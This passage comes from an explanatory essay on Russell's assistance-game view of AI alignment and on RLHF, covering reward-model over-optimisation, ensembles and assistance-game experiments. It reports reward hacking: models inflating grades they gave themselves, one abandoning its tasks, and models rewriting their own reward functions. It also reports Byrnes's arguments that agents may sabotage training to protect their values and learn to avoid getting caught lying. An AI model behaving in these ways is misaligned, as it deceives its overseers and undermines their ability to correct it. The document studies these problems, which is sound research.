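Tan and colleagues would instead align a machine with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. For a general assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is uncertain what someone wants and doesn't claim to know the best answer to a hard choice. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help them harm others.

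Tan and colleagues, like Russell, treat feedback as evidence, but they think it teaches the machine a standard of helpfulness rather than the rater's own preferences. People who rate a language model's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless each answer is, not how much they would like to receive it themselves.

Tan and colleagues also describe a more technical way to reduce the incentive to manipulate. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 1 for a hard task and 10 for an easy one, and the user decides which task to set. If the assistant adds up rewards across tasks, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask for the easy one. They suggest extending Thornley's idea about shutdown so that the assistant compares outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of tasks. It would then have no consistent tendency to push the user towards either task. They say it is still unclear how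 to build this at scale.

*Position* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but objects to negotiated standards. If the parties hold values below some acceptable minimum, the negotiation may endorse those values. The paper would make a non-negotiable minimum the primary objective, and it accepts that this would rule out many preferences people have. Negotiated standards also leave the original problem partly unsolved, because an AI that talks to millions of people could influence the standards too. A good assistant must not manipulate people, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes in values.

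### A reply from Russell's side

The best reply is that Russell means something much broader by "preferences" than these critics do. He defines them as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. A complete future includes how Harriet comes to change, whether anyone deceives her, which promises she keeps and how other people fare. Her preferences therefore already include her views about her own development, and she can rank a future in which an app turns her into a contented gambler below one in which she carries on with her crosswords. Tan and colleagues themselves accept that a utility function over whole sequences of events can represent goals, such as keeping a promise, that are hard to express with simple reward functions.

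Defenders of Russell's view can also accept the ideal of a good assistant as a practical guide. Tan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a machine follows from the standard that makes its results good. People might well prefer futures in which assistants don't manipulate them or pretend that hard choices are easy. The machine would then follow the ideal of a good assistant as its procedure, and preferences over complete futures would remain the standard.

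Russell said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that the variety of human values is "far from impossible to handle", for example by a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. This is the weaker part of the reply. Adding up utilities requires a common scale between people, and Tan and colleagues argue that any such scale needs a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide. The broad definition also doesn't fill the gaps in people's preferences. Someone who can't rank two countries as places to live probably can't rank two complete futures that differ in which one they live in.

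The broad definition doesn't settle which of a person's rankings counts, either. Derek can rank complete futures before he becomes a poet and again afterwards, and the two rankings may conflict. A designer could use the ranking he had before the machine began to influence him, since the machine couldn't change it. This need not lock in his old tastes if he wanted, at that time, to be free to reconsider later. But it makes later evidence harder to use. If Derek says years afterwards that he hates poetry, the machine has to work out whether he is revealing a preference he always had, using the freedom he wanted to keep, or expressing a preference the machine gave him.

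## How far present AI systems treat feedback as evidence

Russell's ideal learner assigns a probability to every possible objective, considers all of them when it plans, and updates the probabilities as signals arrive. Companies that train language models on human feedback start similarly, with a model of how people's preferences produce their answers. They then usually choose a single estimate of those preferences and train the language model to score well on it.

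### From comparisons to a score

In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model r to their answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual likelihood. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = exp(r(x, y₂)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. A response that scores 1 higher than the other should win 73.1 percent of comparisons, the same figure as for Harriet's coffee. The developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable.

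In the second stage, they adjust the language model to maximise

average r(x, y) − λ × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the price of moving. A simpler method, called *best-of-n*, leaves the language model as it is. It generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

The first stage treats people's answers as evidence, with a set of candidate reward models and a likelihood for each, but keeps only the best-fitting candidate. The second stage treats that candidate's scores as the objective, and its formula has no term for how reliable a score is. A response that every plausible reward model would score at 3 counts the same as one that half of them would score at 6 and half at 0.

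This would matter less if r were the average of the plausible candidates, since an agent that can learn nothing more does best by maximising that average. But r is the best-fitting candidate, which can be far from the average on responses unlike any that people compared, and the second stage optimises for high scores wherever they occur. A language model can also learn more by asking clarifying questions during a conversation, but *AssistanceZero* points out that training for highly rated single responses discourages this.

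### When higher scores mean worse answers

If training pushes the reward model's score high enough, the quality of the responses can start to fall, which is called *over-optimisation*. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

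For best-of-n, the true gain closely followed the formula

gain = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the Boltzmann formula.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. At d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, but both the rise and the fall took more divergence.

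Larger reward models and more comparisons improved results and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the model for diverging from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Some of the shortfall arises because some responses are selected when noise has raised their scores. If each score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, a response that scores 4 above average has an expected true value only 2 above average. A Bayesian who knew this would halve every score's distance from the average, but the ranking wouldn't change, so the top-scoring response would still be the best choice. Gao and colleagues conclude that such simple noise can't explain why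 the true score falls. Some errors must be larger or more systematic among the responses that optimisation selects.

Weakening the penalty magnifies such errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 and scores the rest correctly, training inflates the odds of that response by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

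Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Some methods fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, following the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

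Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of feedback can take a model. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K).

Allowing much more divergence than log M therefore risks over-optimisation with no further gain. If divergence is not the limit, doubling the gain requires making log M four times as large, for example by raising M from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The theory assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. But the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

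### Restoring the uncertainty

Training several reward models on the same comparisons and checking where they disagree can recover some of the lost uncertainty. Such an *ensemble* is a rough substitute for a posterior. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five separate *pretrainings* (the initial training on general text). The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretrainings scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on both tasks that used human comparisons.

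Ensembles of five reward models gave better results than single reward models. In summarising online posts, a larger reward model compared the best-of-n summaries with those of the original language model. It rated the best-of-n summaries higher 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90 percent with five that were pretrained separately.

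The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so they agree even far from their training data, and their agreement can be mistaken for certainty.

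Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the result of training against its average score approaches the result of training against the average of all the reward models it could have included. If that average is right, the remaining loss shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If the average is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more closely. Harriet's ratings had the same problem when the app always asked her just after she had smelled coffee.

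An estimate of uncertainty can also change which response wins. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty to best-of-n:

cautious score = r(x, y) − k × uncertainty about r(x, y),

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose one response scores 3 with an uncertainty of 2, and another scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5. With k = 1 their cautious scores are 1 and 2, so the second wins. Like the robot that avoided unfamiliar lava, this method adds an aversion to risk that doesn't follow from treating feedback as evidence. It also needs the uncertainty to be high where the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues tried a similar penalty based on disagreement within the ensemble, and it usually did no better than the plain average.

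In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build uncertainty into the reward model. Their model bases each score on a few hidden factors and is designed to rely less on superficial features such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimisation.

All these methods improve the scorer, but the language model still learns from a single number for each response, so the methods give it no reason to ask what a user wants. At most, they make it less likely to exploit a mistake in the scorer.

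### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some AI safety researchers think it is a mistake to assume that a trained network has any view of its reward. In common training methods, the network never receives the reward as an input. A separate program uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, making the computation that led to a well-rewarded action more likely in similar situations.

Suppose Harriet trains Robbie by pressing a button each time it clears the table. Each press strengthens the computations that recognise dirty plates and carry them to the sink. If Robbie later discovers the button, it may not want to press it, because its training never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change Robbie so that it no longer clears tables. On this account, Robbie wants clean tables. It doesn't want reward, as the constitutive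 reading says it would, or use reward as evidence about what Harriet wants.

These researchers also reject the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean tables. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people want many other things. This objection is weaker for language models, which learn about rewards, graders and training from text before reinforcement learning begins. They could therefore already have a motive to please the grader, which training could then strengthen.

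One objection to this account is that feedback can never be evidence against the motive to get a high score, because an agent with that motive scores at least as well as one that aims for good work, even when the scorer makes a mistake. Everitt and Hutter's learner faced the same difficulty with the candidate objective "the sensor shows a high number". If a large network starts with the beginnings of both motives, more training won't remove the wrong one. One response is that training strengthens whichever motive produced the rewarded behaviour, so the motive that formed first may persist if good work and high scores always coincide during training. Which side is right depends on how networks learn, so the answer may differ between training methods.

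Byrnes thinks that agents that plan ahead generally pursue what they have learned to value, not the reward itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he asks when they might come to want reward as well. He expects a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward among other things, rather than a strong one, in which it wants nothing else.

One of his reasons is that this kind of learning happens only when a reward differs from what the agent expected. A child learns that sweets are rewarding, and learning stops once the child fully expects the reward. When the child finds out years later that certain brain signals predict the same reward, there is no longer any error to correct, so the child doesn't start to want those signals for their own sake. Learning also tends to credit whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the reward itself arrives too late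 to be credited.

An agent with no interest in reward may still be unsafe to correct, because it may treat feedback mainly as a threat to its values. Byrnes expects that, by default, an agent that understands how rewards change its values will try to sabotage that process to protect the values it has.

In the later post *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes two ways training can go wrong. If training continues long enough, the agent's values may fit the reward function too closely, including its mistakes. For example, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught. If training stops early, the agent may be left with values that depend on accidents of its training. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to avoid both problems.

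### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting found that models inflated their grades when those grades served as the reward, and they also prove why this should be expected. If an agent can set its reward to the maximum at any time, and honest work can never earn that much, its best strategy is to always set the reward to the maximum, however much it values the future.

In one experiment, the models received the same prompts whether or not the grades they gave counted as their reward. Any extra grade inflation when the grades counted must therefore come from the models' control over their reward.

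The inflation was much smaller on a task with a clear right answer than on the news summaries. When the models judged whether a film review was positive, they overstated their accuracy by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two models mostly stopped doing the tasks, while the other still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right as it inflated its grades.

These results don't show whether the models wanted reward. The training method makes any output that earned a high reward more likely, and here that output was a high grade. A network could learn to write high grades without representing reward. A better test would offer a trained model a choice between doing good work for no reward and getting a reward for no work.

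A learner that treats signals as evidence would take into account that it had written the grade itself, and would learn as little from it as Robbie learned from pressing Harriet's coffee button. The training program in the experiment did not distinguish a grade the model had written itself from any other grade.

A second experiment found a similar pattern, although the model could not simply write down a grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems using its own evaluations of its solutions instead of the correct answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother but did not prevent the decline. The model seemed to learn to write solutions that all the evaluators rated highly.

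In both experiments, the designers gave the model a weak scorer, and the model learned to exploit it in training. In rare cases in 2024, models rewrote their own reward functions, which came closer to deliberate tampering. Africa and Ting caution that separating the grades from the reward may not be enough for a more capable model, which might still inflate the grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy it.

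### An assistance game in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero*, which Russell co-wrote, departs from RLHF by training an assistant to play an assistance game, in which the assistant shares a person's payoff but has to work out what it is. The person is building a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The person can see the plan of the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but the assistant can't. Both players gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

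Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. An assistant that didn't yet know the plan mostly lost points by building, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, raised its share of the house to about 7 percent. The paper warns that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to place the blocks itself.

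The successful method separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

- which action looks best for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- what the person will do next
- how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house

The last of these serves as a posterior. The assistant simulates sequences of moves and scores each one by averaging over the houses it treats as possible, as Dewey's value learner does. It predicts each location separately, so it never has to list the 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans.

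The assistant also needs a model of the person. The paper compared eight models, based on recordings of five people. Models that assumed people were rational, or roughly Boltzmann-rational, predicted real players badly and led to the least helpful assistants. The best models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

The paper compared the finished assistant with two others by having a simulated person build houses with each. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as autocomplete does. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the *supervised fine-tuning* that usually comes before RLHF.

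| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out full RLHF because it is hard to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up.

Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with the new assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. With its help they needed significantly fewer actions than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it would remove the other extra blocks, treating that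 one action as evidence about the whole plan.

The experiment shows that an assistant can act well under uncertainty about a very large number of goals, but it doesn't address where the goals come from. During training, the program had the plan of every house and could calculate the true reward exactly. Nobody can calculate such a reward for what people want from life, or even from most conversations. In the experiment, nothing the assistant did could change which house the person wanted, either.

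The paper also sketches a version for language models. One model would play a user with a written description of a task, a second would act as the assistant, and a third would read the description and judge the finished conversation. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions, and it would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would have the description of what the user wanted. But the judge would be another imperfect scorer, so training against it could lead to over-optimisation as well.

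### Language models that keep track of what a user might want

Some later systems do keep explicit beliefs about a person's goal. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot keeps an exact posterior, but its main example has only two possible goals, each a shape that a person wants to build from blocks. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper infers a builder's goal at every step and generates the possible goals itself. The helper must choose a goal early enough to save the builder much time, but if it chooses too early and is wrong, it may have to undo what it has built.

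Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary language models without further training. Their assistant treats a conversation as an assistance game. The language model rates how well each possible meaning fits the conversation, and the assistant uses these ratings in place of likelihoods. The model could instead calculate the probability of the user's exact words under each meaning, but typing errors and text length can distort that probability.

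In the question-answering test, when the assistant could respond only once, methods that asked questions just to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but, with one of the models tested, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In the simulated kitchen, the assistant satisfied about as many preferences as one that always asked, while asking about an eleventh as many questions, even when it had no examples of other users' preferences.

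This is closer to Russell's proposal than RLHF is, since the assistant treats what the user says as evidence and estimates what it would gain by asking. But a single language model proposes the possible meanings, rates them, simulates the user and scores the results, so the same blind spot can affect every step. If the model never generates the possibility that a user has a nut allergy, the assistant in effect gives it zero probability. It won't ask about allergies unless the user says something that leads the model to include them.
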